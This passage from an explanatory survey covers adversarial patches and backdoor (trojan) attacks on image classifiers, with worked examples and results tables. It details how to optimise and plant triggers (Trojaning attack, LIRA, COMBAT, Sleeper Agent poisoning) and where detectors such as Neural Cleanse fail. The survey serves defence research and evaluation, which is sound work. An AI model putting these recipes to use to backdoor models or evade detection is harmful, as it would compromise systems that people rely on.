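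For a 2% patch on ImageNet, HiCert's certified accuracy was 0.1 percentage points below its accuracy on clean images, compared with 9.1 points for the best earlier method. But HiCert must also warn about some clean images. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can also exploit detection by triggering warnings on purpose, which leaves the system without an answer. This matters most where no person is available to take over.

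*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses PatchCleanser's inability to certify images that already contain a patch. It applies up to four masks at once. If the predictions on the masked images are consistent enough, it certifies that the class it returns is the one it would have returned without the patch. The guarantee assumes at most one patch, no larger than the stated size. The table compares MRCert with PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, on ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels.

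| Patch size | Defence | Accuracy, clean images | Certified, clean images | Certified even after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 (0.5%) | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | not possible |
| 16 × 16 (0.5%) | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 × 32 (2%) | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | not possible |
| 32 × 32 (2%) | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert's numbers fall quickly with patch size because the classifier has to recognise the object with up to four larger masks over it. In a test with an actual attack on 500 photographs, 32 × 32 patches reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to zero. PatchCURE returned the correct class for 62.2% of the patched images and MRCert for 49.0%. But MRCert could certify its answer for 24.8% of them, and PatchCURE for none.

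### Training against patches

Another defence is to train the model on patched images. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when the attacker can respond. They optimised a patch to hide people from the detector YOLOv10, trained the detector on images containing the patch, then optimised a new patch against the retrained detector and repeated the cycle.

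The original detector's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 with plain grey patches, which controlled for the effect of hiding part of a person. When each round of training used only the latest patch, optimised patches lowered this score by a further 0.10 on average across all combinations of patch and detector. Using three patches per round, or keeping the patches from earlier rounds, made the detectors more robust.

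Adversarial training barely affected performance on clean images, where precision stayed between 0.58 and 0.59 in the single-patch experiment. But detectors that had learned to resist earlier patches remained vulnerable to new ones, and their precision only partly recovered to its level with grey patches. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. They tested only the detection of people, and other settings might have produced stronger patches. Each patch took about three and a half hours to compute, so they could not run enough rounds to tell whether the detector or the attacker eventually gains a lasting advantage.

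## Optimising the trigger before it is planted, from 2018

An adversarial patch exploits a model without changing it. An attacker who can also change the model has less need to search for an effective pattern, because training can link almost any pattern to a class. In BadNets, a single bright pixel and a yellow square both worked as triggers. From 2018, some attackers still optimised their triggers first, because a model needs less retraining to respond to a pattern that already affects it. Their results are harder to interpret, since part of a trigger's effect may come from the original model.

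### The advantage of a head start

In the four-pixel score, the weights are (3, −1, 0.5, 0.5). Suppose an attacker wants a one-pixel trigger that raises the score by 6 when the pixel changes from 0 to 1. Retraining has to raise the pixel's weight by 5.5 if the trigger is the fourth pixel, but by only 3 if it is the first. When both pixels are equally bright in ordinary images, the smaller change disturbs the scores of clean images less.

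But the first pixel raises the original model's score by 3, half of the intended effect, while the fourth raises it by only 0.5. Researchers can measure how much of the effect the attacker planted by stamping the same trigger on images and giving them to a model trained without poisoned data. If that model also assigns the images to the attacker's class, the trigger is mostly an ordinary adversarial pattern. Gu and colleagues ran such a test with their yellow square, but many later studies of optimised triggers leave it out.

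### Exciting a chosen neuron

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, considered an attacker who downloads a published model, alters it without access to the training data and republishes it. They found that an arbitrary logo has a small effect on many neurons and a strong effect on none, so linking it to a class means enlarging many weights, which damages the model's normal behaviour. In one early design, they kept an arbitrary trigger, looked for the neurons that responded to it and strengthened the links from those neurons to the attacker's class. This reduced their face-recognition model's accuracy on clean images from 78% to 65%, and the model assigned 64% of images stamped with the trigger to the attacker's class.

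Their final method starts from a neuron and builds the trigger to suit it:

1. Choose a mask, such as a square or the outline of a logo, and a layer in the middle of the network.
2. In that layer, pick the neuron whose incoming weights have the largest total size, because the input can move it easily.
3. Adjust the pixels under the mask by gradient descent to bring the neuron's output close to a high target value. The rest of the image stays at zero.
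4. Make substitute training images by adjusting an average face until the model assigns it to each class with high confidence.
5. Retrain the layers after the chosen neuron. Each substitute image appears once with its own class and once with the trigger and the attacker's class.

In the face-recognition model, step 3 raised the output of one neuron from 0 to 107. Retraining then strengthened the link from that neuron to the attacker's class and lowered other weights to compensate. When Liu and colleagues picked a neuron at random instead, the search could not change its output. That attack succeeded on 47.4% of stamped images, compared with 91.6% for the neuron chosen by its weights, and accuracy on clean images was 14 percentage points lower.

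A smaller trigger gave a lower success rate and cost more clean accuracy:

| Area of the trigger | Loss of clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of the image | 22.8 points | 71.5% |
| 7% | 6.1 points | 98.8% |
| 10% | 0 points | 100% |

Making the trigger more transparent also weakened it. At 70% transparency, a trigger covering 7% of the image succeeded on only 36.2% of photographs of people the model had learned to recognise. It succeeded on 91.0% of photographs of strangers, probably because the model had no strong competing prediction for them.

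Liu and colleagues also tried optimising the trigger directly for the attacker's class, as in an adversarial patch. The search raised the output for that class to 0.987, but after retraining, the trigger succeeded on only 18.7% of stamped images, while a trigger built around an inner neuron succeeded on all of them. Liu and colleagues explain that targeting the output leaves no later layers to retrain. The blank background in step 3 may also have lowered the success rate, because the trigger was not optimised to overcome the features of a real face. Brown and colleagues had averaged over many photographs for this reason, and a trigger optimised their way might have done better.

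The attack also worked on other kinds of models. A five-word trigger made a text classifier label 90.8% of test sentences positive, and a billboard made a simulated car drive off the road.

Liu and colleagues ran a partial control with a clean model. They took an age-recognition model, with and without the backdoor, and retrained its last two layers to recognise gender. The trigger lowered the clean version's accuracy from 76.7% to 74.8% and the backdoored version's from 76.2% to 56.0%, so the pattern did little harm by itself. But this test measures errors on a new task, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often their triggers produced the attacker's class in the original models.

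### Placing the trigger where the model looks

In *ATTEQ-NN* (2022), Gong, Chen and colleagues optimised the trigger's position as well as its pixels. They trained a second classifier that produces attention maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the answer. They computed maps for images of the attacker's class, took the one closest to the average and used its highest-weighted pixels, which need not be adjacent, as the mask. They then adjusted the pixels to excite a neuron that images of the attacker's class often activate, and alternated between improving the trigger and retraining the model.

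The table compares attack success rates, in percent, for different shares of poisoned images. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. BadNets uses a plain white square here, and RobNet, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, uses an optimised, visible trigger.

| Images and share poisoned | BadNets | Trojaning attack | RobNet | ATTEQ-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 0.1% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 17.0 | 96.5 |
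| CIFAR-100, 0.5% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 97.3 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 3% | 90.4 | 95.6 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Traffic signs, 0.3% | 22.0 | 25.6 | 26.8 | 90.9 |
| Traffic signs, 1% | 96.3 | 96.7 | 98.8 | 96.8 |

The white square works nearly as well as the optimised triggers once the attacker poisons enough images, so the main benefit of optimisation is that it takes fewer of them. Optimisation alone is not enough, though, because the Trojaning attack does hardly better than the white square at low poisoning rates. It chooses a neuron by its incoming weights, regardless of the attacker's target class, while RobNet and ATTEQ-NN choose one that images of the target class often activate. Pushing the classifier towards the target class from the start therefore seems to matter more than causing a strong reaction somewhere in the network.

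Position matters most for very small triggers. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, moving a four-pixel trigger from the bottom right corner to the pixels chosen by attention raised the success rate from 58.3% to 95.6%. With a sixteen-pixel trigger, the same move raised the rate only from 95.6% to 98.1%.

A trigger that activates features of the attacker's target class, in the regions the model uses to recognise that class, is much like an adversarial patch. Gong and colleagues do not test their trigger on an unpoisoned model. The BadNets results can't replace this control, because they only show how hard it is to plant a white square. On CIFAR-100 the trigger is four partly transparent pixels, and it would be surprising if so few could send most images to one chosen class without any poisoning. But part of the 96.5% success rate at 0.1% poisoning could still come from the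 original model's response to the trigger.

### A different trigger for every image

A fixed trigger gives defenders a single pattern to look for. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, avoided this with a generator that makes a new trigger for each image. Their attacker controls the training process and trains the generator and the classifier together. Each time an image comes up in training, the attacker treats it in one of three ways:

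- in 80% of cases, the image stays clean and keeps its correct label;
- in 10%, it carries its own trigger and gets the attacker's label;
- in 10%, it carries a trigger made for another image and keeps its correct label.

The last case teaches the classifier to ignore a trigger on the wrong image. Without further pressure, the generator would still settle on one pattern for all images. Nguyen and Tran therefore add a diversity loss for each pair of images x and x′, where g(x) is the pattern made for x:

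‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

If two images are 10 apart and their patterns are 5 apart, this loss is 2. If the patterns are only 0.1 apart, it is 100.

| Images | Accuracy, clean | Attack success rate | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% |

The last column shows that the classifier responds to a trigger on the image it was made for, but mostly not on other images. But this test cannot replace a clean-model control. A perturbation calculated for one image often fails on others, so a generator of ordinary adversarial perturbations might also pass this test. Nguyen and Tran describe triggers that vary between images as hard to distinguish from adversarial noise.

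### Training the trigger and the classifier as one problem

Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA* (2021), also trained a generator and a classifier together, but they limited the trigger to changes too faint to see. They describe the task as a constrained optimisation problem with two levels. Write θ for the weights of the classifier f, ξ for the weights of the generator g, and c for the attacker's class. The outer problem is:

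minimise over θ the sum of α · loss(f(x), y) + β · loss(f(x + g(x)), c)

The sum runs over all training images. Its first part rewards correct answers on clean images, and its second part rewards the attacker's answer on triggered ones. Doan and colleagues give both parts equal weight. The generator in the second part has to solve an inner problem of its own:

minimise over ξ the sum of loss(f(x + g(x)), c), subject to ‖g(x)‖∞ ≤ ε

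For any given classifier, the inner problem is thus to find the most effective generator within the budget. A scaled tanh at the end of the generator enforces this budget.

An exact solution would require training a new generator after every change to the classifier. Doan and colleagues instead keep two versions of the generator, a working version and a copy, and repeat these steps for each batch of images:

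1. Take one trial training step with the classifier, using clean images and images triggered by the copy.
2. Improve the copy so that the trial classifier gives its images the attacker's class.
3. Discard the trial step and train the real classifier on clean images and images triggered by the working version.

After each pass through the training data, the copy replaces the working version. After 50 passes, the generator stays fixed and only the classifier continues to train. Without this second stage, the classifier did not reach normal accuracy on clean images, except on handwritten digits.

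In LIRA, both networks lower the same loss on triggered images. The classifier's own goals can conflict, because learning the trigger can reduce its accuracy on clean images. Doan and colleagues compare the process to generative adversarial networks, in which rapid alternation between two networks can make training unstable. The comparison is only partly apt, because those networks train against each other.

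With perturbations limited to 0.005, about 1.3 on the 0 to 255 scale, the triggers succeeded on 100% of images in four datasets. Accuracy on clean images was about the same as for classifiers without a backdoor. Doan and colleagues also explained the attack to 40 people and asked them to tell original traffic signs from triggered ones. The participants were wrong 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing.

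In a harder version of the attack, the trigger is meant to make the classifier answer with the class that follows the correct one on the list. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, this succeeded on 59% of images. That is close to the most one could expect, because the classifier has to recognise an object before it can shift the answer, and its accuracy on clean images was 58%.

Doan and colleagues found little difference between budgets from 0.001 to 0.1. But with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level. Saving the image in an ordinary file would round that change away, so a trigger that faint would work only if the attacker could feed unrounded numbers to the classifier.

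They do not test their triggers on a clean model. Their budget is about an eighth of the 10/255 common in work on universal perturbations, so existing sensitivity is unlikely to explain all of the success. But the generator tailors each trigger to its image, and tailored perturbations can be much smaller than universal ones, so we can't tell from the trigger's size how much of its effect is planted.

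### Faint changes in training, a visible patch afterwards

Most of the attacks described so far give poisoned images the wrong label, so anyone who inspects the training data might notice a dog labelled "aeroplane". Clean-label attacks avoid this by altering only images that already belong to the attacker's target class. They are harder because the classifier can learn from the picture and ignore the trigger. When Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues tried BadNets without changing any labels (*COMBAT*, 2024), it succeeded on only 5.5% of CIFAR-10 images.

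Sleeper Agent, which Souri and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the attacker's chosen trigger patch out of the training data. The attacker adds faint perturbations to correctly labelled images and optimises them so that training on these images moves the model's weights in the same direction as training on patched, mislabelled images would.

The measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients with respect to the weights. Suppose training on patched, mislabelled images would change two weights by (3, 4). If training on the perturbed images changes them by (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 1 and the model moves in the same direction. A change of (0.8, −0.6) has a cosine of 0 and, to a first approximation, does nothing to plant the backdoor.

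The size limit ε in Sleeper Agent applies to the perturbed training images. Once the model is in use, the attacker activates the backdoor with the patch, which is plainly visible and can use the full range of pixel values. In LIRA, the limit applies to the trigger itself, so the same ε can mean a nearly invisible trigger in LIRA and a plainly visible one in Sleeper Agent.

The limit on changes to the training images affects how to read comparisons between attacks. Huynh and colleagues reran Sleeper Agent on CIFAR-10 and obtained a success rate of 60.9% with a limit of 12/255, but only 10.6% with 4/255. The lower figure is a poor measure of how strongly a model reacts to the patch once it has learned the backdoor, because a tighter limit leaves less room to plant the backdoor through the training images.

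A clean-model control matters less when the patch is arbitrary, because nobody has searched for a pattern that favours the attacker's class. It would still help measure the errors caused by covering part of the picture.

### Learning a trigger without changing the labels

Huynh and colleagues wanted an optimised trigger that works even when the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. The best trigger depends on the poisoned classifier, but the victim trains that classifier only after receiving the poisoned data. In COMBAT, the attacker therefore trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's model.

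For each batch, the surrogate first trains on clean images and on some images of the attacker's class that carry the current trigger. The generator then adjusts its triggers so that the surrogate assigns triggered images of every class to the attacker's class. The surrogate has a similar role to the classifier in LIRA, but the attacker doesn't deliver it to the victim, who receives only the poisoned images and trains a new classifier on them.

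On CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned half of the images in one class, or 5% of the whole collection. With a budget of 10/255, the trigger succeeded on 97.7% of test images. The rates were 99.8% on photographs of faces and 83.8% on ten ImageNet classes. When Huynh and colleagues poisoned only 25 CIFAR-10 images and raised the budget to 16/255, the attack still succeeded 72.3% of the time.

### What the clean-model term reveals

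During development, Huynh and colleagues noticed that the generator tended to "cheat". It learned perturbations that sent images to the attacker's class whether or not the victim had trained on poisoned data. They prevented this by adding a term to the generator's loss that involves a second classifier h, trained only on clean data and then left unchanged. Write x′ for the triggered image, y for its correct class and c for the attacker's class. The generator then minimises:

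loss(f(x′), c) + 0.8 · loss(h(x′), y) + a penalty on the size of the trigger

The aim of the first part is for the surrogate f to output the attacker's class, and the aim of the second is for the clean classifier h to still output the correct one.

They then trained victims of three designs on CIFAR-10, with and without poisoned images. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent.

| Victim's design | Without the term: poisoned | Without the term: clean | With the term: poisoned | With the term: clean |
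|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 97.7 | 6.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.9 | 92.5 | 98.7 | 13.7 |
| VGG13 | 93.2 | 79.8 | 97.1 | 4.6 |

Without the term, poisoning added only 3.4 percentage points on the first design and 1.4 on the second. Judged by the 94.7% alone, the backdoor would look highly successful, but the same trigger worked almost as well on a model without one. With the term, poisoning accounted for 91.1 of the 97.7 points on the first design.

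The surrogate and the clean classifier h both used the first design, but the term also worked on the other two designs. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that adversarial perturbations tend to transfer between networks. A pattern that does not fool one clean network is less likely to fool another.

The term also made the backdoor slightly stronger. One possible reason is that the poisoned images belong to the attacker's class, so a trigger that already pushes images towards that class makes them even easier to classify. Their loss is then close to zero, and the model learns little from them. The model has more to learn when the trigger has no effect on a clean model. Huynh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

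The four-pixel score shows the effect of the term. Suppose again that poisoning has raised the fourth weight from 0.5 to 20, and that the L-infinity budget is 0.1. A search on the poisoned score alone returns (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which raises that score by 2.45. The same pattern raises the clean score by 0.5, enough to change the clean model's answer if its score was −0.4. If the search instead maximises the difference between the two gains, only the fourth pixel affects that difference, and a small penalty on size keeps the others at zero. The resulting pattern, (0, 0, 0, 0.1), raises the poisoned score by 2, which is less than a fifth below the first pattern's gain. It raises the clean score by only 0.05, too little to change the clean model's answer.

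This makes the missing controls in the earlier studies more important. COMBAT's generator learned to produce an adversarial perturbation without an explicit objective to do so, because the rest of the loss rewarded only keeping the trigger small and sending images to the attacker's class. Other methods that optimise a trigger for the same goal could also produce adversarial perturbations. The risk is probably greatest when the search uses a normally trained model, as in ATTEQ-NN's first round. Huynh and colleagues describe Narcissus, a clean-label attack that optimises one trigger on a clean surrogate, as quite similar to an adversarial attack. In their runs it succeeded on 89.1% of CIFAR-10 images, but they do not report its success on an unpoisoned model.

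*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term in an attack whose backdoor stays inactive until the model's owner deletes certain training images at the attacker's request. On CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded on 3.9% of images with a clean model and on 87.9% with the activated backdoor, so most of its effect comes from the backdoor. But Zhao and colleagues did not test the attack without the term. Another part of their loss requires the poisoned model to classify triggered images correctly before activation, which could also discourage ordinary adversarial perturbations. The COMBAT comparison is therefore better evidence of the term's effect.

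Even when a trigger never fools a clean model, the model's existing sensitivity to it can provide part of the effect the attacker needs. If the clean four-pixel score is −0.4, a trigger that raises it by 0.3 leaves the answer unchanged and counts as a failure in the control. But the attacker then needs to plant only enough extra sensitivity to cover the remaining 0.1.

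## Searching a model for a planted trigger, from 2019

Huynh and colleagues had a clean model for comparison, so they could measure how much of their trigger's effect came from the backdoor they planted. Someone who downloads a classifier usually has no clean copy and doesn't know whether it contains a trigger. But they can search it for patterns it reacts to strongly. Trigger inversion tries to detect a backdoor by searching for a small pattern that makes the classifier assign inputs to one class.

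*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known way to search a model for a planted trigger. For each class, a defender finds the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign every image to that class, then checks whether one of these patterns is unusually small. Suppose an attacker has trained a classifier to label any image with a certain 16-pixel square as a speed-limit sign. The smallest pattern for that class then needs at most 16 pixels, while the smallest patterns for the other classes should be much larger because those classes have no planted trigger.

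### A mask and a pattern for each class

For each class c, Neural Cleanse searches for a mask m and a pattern p that

minimise the sum of loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), c) + λ·‖m‖₁

over a set of clean images x, where f is the classifier. This is the patch formula again, but now the search also chooses the mask, and so the pattern's position and shape. A mask value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. At 0.3, for example, the altered pixel is 30% pattern and 70% original image. The search needs these intermediate values because it cannot compute a gradient for a mask that jumps from 0 to 1.

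For a mask of zeros and ones, the L1 norm is the number of covered pixels. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern still makes the model classify more than 99% of the clean images as class c.

### The anomaly index

The search produces one mask size per class. To decide whether the smallest is suspicious, Wang and colleagues compute an anomaly index:

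|size − median size| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the median of the distances between the sizes and their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. The test flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Here are made-up mask sizes for a classifier with ten classes.

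| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 85 | 11 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 115 | 19 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 12 | 84 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 103 | 7 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 78 | 18 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 94 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 124 | 28 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 90 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 107 | 11 | 0.7 |

The median size is 96 and the median distance is 11, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 11, or 16.3. Class 3 has an index of 84/16.3 = 5.2, and the test flags it. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the outlier itself raises it to 29, which would put class 3 only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean.

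The index fails if the planted trigger is too large. With a mask of 70 instead of 12, class 3 would have an index of 1.6, and the test would miss any mask larger than 63. It also fails if too many classes have triggers. Suppose five classes had masks of 12, 14, 15, 18 and 20, and the other five had the five largest masks in the table. The median would be 59, halfway between the two groups, and the smallest mask would have an index of only 0.7.

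Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the test can never flag anything when there are only two classes. If the masks have sizes 10 and 100, the median is 55 and each size is 45 away from it. The index is therefore 1/1.4826, or 0.67, and any two different sizes give the same result.

### What Neural Cleanse found

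Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four with the BadNets method, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models from Liu and colleagues' Trojaning attack, with triggers covering 7%. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The table compares the L1 norms of the planted and recovered masks.

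| Model | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojaning attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojaning attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

Every recovered trigger succeeded on more than 97.5% of images. The triggers recovered from the BadNets models appeared in the same place as the planted square, though some pixels were missing or the wrong colour. In the other two models, they appeared elsewhere and looked different. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may not learn the trigger's exact shape, and that the penalty on the mask then removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need.

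The test also flagged 23 uninfected classes in the YouTube Face model, which recognises 1,283 people. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of the 1,283 classes would fall below the threshold by chance, so false alarms are unsurprising, although the clean version of the model produced none.

Searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only the searches for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and 100 random classes. They needed the random classes to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes.

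On traffic signs, the test missed square triggers larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, and became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had triggers. With that many triggers, the search still recovered the right patterns, and only the comparison between classes failed. If a backdoor works on only one original class, the defender has to search every pair of original and target classes.

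A recovered pattern can also help remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues stamped it on some training images, kept the correct labels and retrained the models briefly. The planted trigger's success rate fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7% in all six models. Switching off the neurons that responded most to the recovered pattern was less reliable. In one Trojaning model, this cut the recovered pattern's success rate to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time, so testing a repair with only the recovered pattern can be misleading.

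Neural Cleanse did much worse on deeper networks. Qiu and colleagues trained four large networks on each of two image collections, making a clean and a backdoored version each time. The trigger covered 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse classified both versions correctly in only one of the eight pairs. It flagged both models in two pairs and missed the backdoor in the other five.

### Replacing the mask with two tanh functions

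In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the product m·p. The search adjusts both factors at once, and each affects the gradient of the other. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered pixel, then the gradient with respect to m is (p − x)·g and the gradient with respect to p is m·g.

If a brighter pixel would help but p starts out darker than the original, raising m would darken the pixel, so the search lowers m instead. Once m is down to 0.01, p gets only 1% of the gradient and hardly moves towards brighter values. The penalty on the mask lowers m further, and the search may never use this pixel even if the best trigger includes it.

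Neural Cleanse also tends to produce many small mask values. Tao and colleagues used it to find a pattern that made a clean CIFAR-10 classifier label planes as dogs. The pattern changed 725 pixels, many of them only slightly, and succeeded on 66% of images. When they removed the weakest changes, the success rate started to fall quickly at about 150 pixels. Their own method changed 39 pixels and succeeded on 83% of images.

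Their method has no mask. It gives each colour value two variables, b₁ for brightening and b₂ for darkening, and computes

x′ = clip(x + M·½(tanh(b₁) + 1) − M·½(tanh(b₂) + 1))

where M is the largest possible pixel value. Each tanh term has two flat ends. When b₁ is far below zero, its term is close to 0 and brightens the pixel hardly at all. When b₁ is far above zero, it brightens the pixel by nearly the full range. The other term works the same way for darkening.

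With separate tanh functions for darkening and brightening, pixels that the search does not need tend to stay unchanged. An unchanged pixel can have both variables at −3, where moving one by 0.1 changes the pixel by only about 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single tanh running from full darkening to full brightening would be steepest at the point where the pixel is unchanged, and the same move would change the pixel by 0.1.

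The pair also makes the loss smoother. Raising b₁ always brightens the pixel or leaves it unchanged, whatever values the other variables take, so one badly chosen variable cannot reverse the effect of another. Tao and colleagues plotted the loss around the best trigger in two random directions. The plot for Neural Cleanse had several dips where a search could get stuck, while the plot for their method descended along a single valley.

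To keep the trigger small, the method adds a penalty that uses the same functions with b₁ and b₂ divided by 10. This stretches the curve, so the penalty still has a noticeable slope near the flat ends. At b₁ = 3, the slope is 0.046 instead of 0.005. A pixel that has reached full brightness can therefore still return to "unchanged" if changing it doesn't help. The penalty counts only the largest change among a pixel's three colour values, so changing all three equally adds no more to the penalty than changing one.

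### How much the new search improved

Tao and colleagues compared four methods on a clean ImageNet classifier. Each method used 50 images to search for a pattern that would make the classifier mistake one class for another. The Carlini–Wagner attack and universal perturbations were designed for other purposes, so Tao and colleagues adapted them to this task. The table gives averages over eight pairs of classes.

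| Method | Changed pixels | Success on unseen images | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, adapted | 1,605 | 1% | 968 |
| Universal perturbation, adapted | 50,174 | 6% | 22 |
| Neural Cleanse | 26,473 | 42% | 9.2 |
| Tao and colleagues | 578 | 62% | 4.3 |

The method was 2.15 times as fast as Neural Cleanse and changed about a forty-sixth as many pixels. In one example, a pattern of 822 pixels, or 1.6% of the image, made the classifier label 70% of unseen sea turtles as kangaroos. Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 pixels and succeeded on 28%. Keeping only the strongest 822 pixels of its pattern lowered its success rate to 22%.

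The comparison is less informative about the two adapted attacks. The universal perturbation could change each pixel by at most 8/255, so it spread across the whole image and was weak at any one place. The Carlini–Wagner version removes the least important pixels after each round and cannot restore any it removed by mistake.

This classifier had no planted backdoor, so the test measures only the quality of the search, not its ability to detect backdoors. A better search also finds smaller patterns in clean models, so it helps a defender only if the patterns for backdoored classes shrink even more. The gains on backdoored models were mixed. Replacing the search in K-Arm, a detector based on Neural Cleanse, raised its accuracy by 2 percentage points from nearly 90%. The improvement was clearer for WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. On four WaNet models, the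 anomaly index rose from 1.03–1.74 with Neural Cleanse to 2.25–3.15 with the new search, so only the new search detected them.

Tao and colleagues also tried replacing the tanh functions in the classifier's input with clipping, while keeping tanh in the penalty. Clipping was faster on clean models and found equally good patterns, but the search needed tanh on backdoored models. They speculate that learning a trigger makes a model's response less linear, so the search has more places to get stuck.

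### Why the search can find a trigger

The search follows gradients, so it can find a backdoor only if the model also reacts to patterns similar to the trigger. Otherwise, the search has no way to detect that a guess is close. In *Gradient Shaping* (2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues found that most backdoors respond to a much wider range of patterns than the exact trigger.

Zhu and colleagues define the trigger effective radius as the smallest change to the pixels under the trigger that makes the model stop predicting the attacker's class, averaged over many images. A large radius means many imperfect copies of the trigger still work and the model's output changes slowly around them. They found that backdoors often tolerate more noise than the model's ordinary task does, and they attribute this to most triggers being simple, often plain geometric shapes.

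Suppose a search starts at a random point on a line from 0 to 1 and succeeds only if it starts inside a certain dip in the loss. If the dip is 0.2 wide, the chance that at least one of ten random starts succeeds is 89%. If it is 0.02 wide, that chance falls to 18%. A narrow dip is also easy to step over, and smaller steps make the search slower and more likely to end in a different dip.

To test the idea, Zhu and colleagues measured the radius for ten kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained ten clean and ten backdoored models and measured how well Neural Cleanse told them apart using AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is chance). Attacks with a larger radius were generally easier to detect, and the radius accounted for 60% of the variation in AUC (r² = 0.60). This supports the explanation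 but does not isolate the radius as the cause, because there were only ten attacks and they also differed in trigger size and training method.

Zhu and colleagues' finding seems to conflict with Tao and colleagues' idea that backdoored models respond less linearly. Both could be true, because Zhu and colleagues measured only the area around the planted trigger, while a search starts outside that area and has to reach it.

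Backdoors commonly have a large radius, but Zhu and colleagues made effective ones with a smaller radius, and Neural Cleanse and three later inversion methods failed to detect them. A negative result from a gradient search is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

### L1 or L2 limits

An L1 limit should suit small, strong triggers. Suppose a score depends on one trigger pixel with a weight of 20 and on 10,000 other pixels with weights of 0.5 or −0.5. With an L1 budget of 1, the search puts the whole change on the trigger pixel and gains 20. With an L2 budget of 1, it gains 53.9, but 86% of that gain comes from tiny changes to the other pixels, so the result is mostly an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

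In practice the advantage is less clear. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 backdoor-removal methods against eight attacks, in 122,236 experiments. Several of the methods search for trigger-like perturbations and then train the model to ignore them. Limiting the perturbation's L1 norm did not significantly improve removal, even for small, concentrated triggers like the BadNets square, and limiting its L2 norm did not guarantee success against smoother triggers.

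But the comparison gives little evidence about the norms themselves. Dunnett and colleagues list three methods as using an L1 limit and tested only one of them, Neural Cleanse, and only on CIFAR-10. They list another method, AWN, under L2, although the formula they give for it limits the L1 norm. The methods also differ in how they repair the model once they have a pattern, so a good search can lead to a poor result.

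Dunnett and colleagues describe ordinary adversarial examples as one of the main problems with L2 searches. These examples are sometimes related to the backdoor. One method, PBE, relies on the observation that untargeted perturbations of a backdoored model often lead to the attacker's class. But in the results that Dunnett and colleagues cite, this happened for at most 61% of images, so many of the perturbations had nothing to do with the planted trigger.

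### Filtering out ordinary perturbations

One way to reduce false findings is to require a single perturbation that works on many images, since most ordinary perturbations work on only one. The methods AWN and i-BAU do this, but Dunnett and colleagues found that both performed poorly. Clean models also have such universal perturbations, so the requirement cannot exclude all false findings.

SAU, another method in the comparison, keeps a fixed copy of the suspect model while it repairs a second copy. For each image, it looks for a perturbation that makes both copies give the same wrong answer, then trains the second copy to stop giving it. The method assumes that a planted trigger has the same effect on both copies, while an ordinary perturbation is more likely to affect them differently.

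SAU was one of only two fine-tuning methods that clearly outperformed plain retraining on clean images. It lowered the attack success rate more consistently but lost more accuracy on clean images. Many repaired models still misclassified images containing the trigger, even if they no longer gave the attacker's class.

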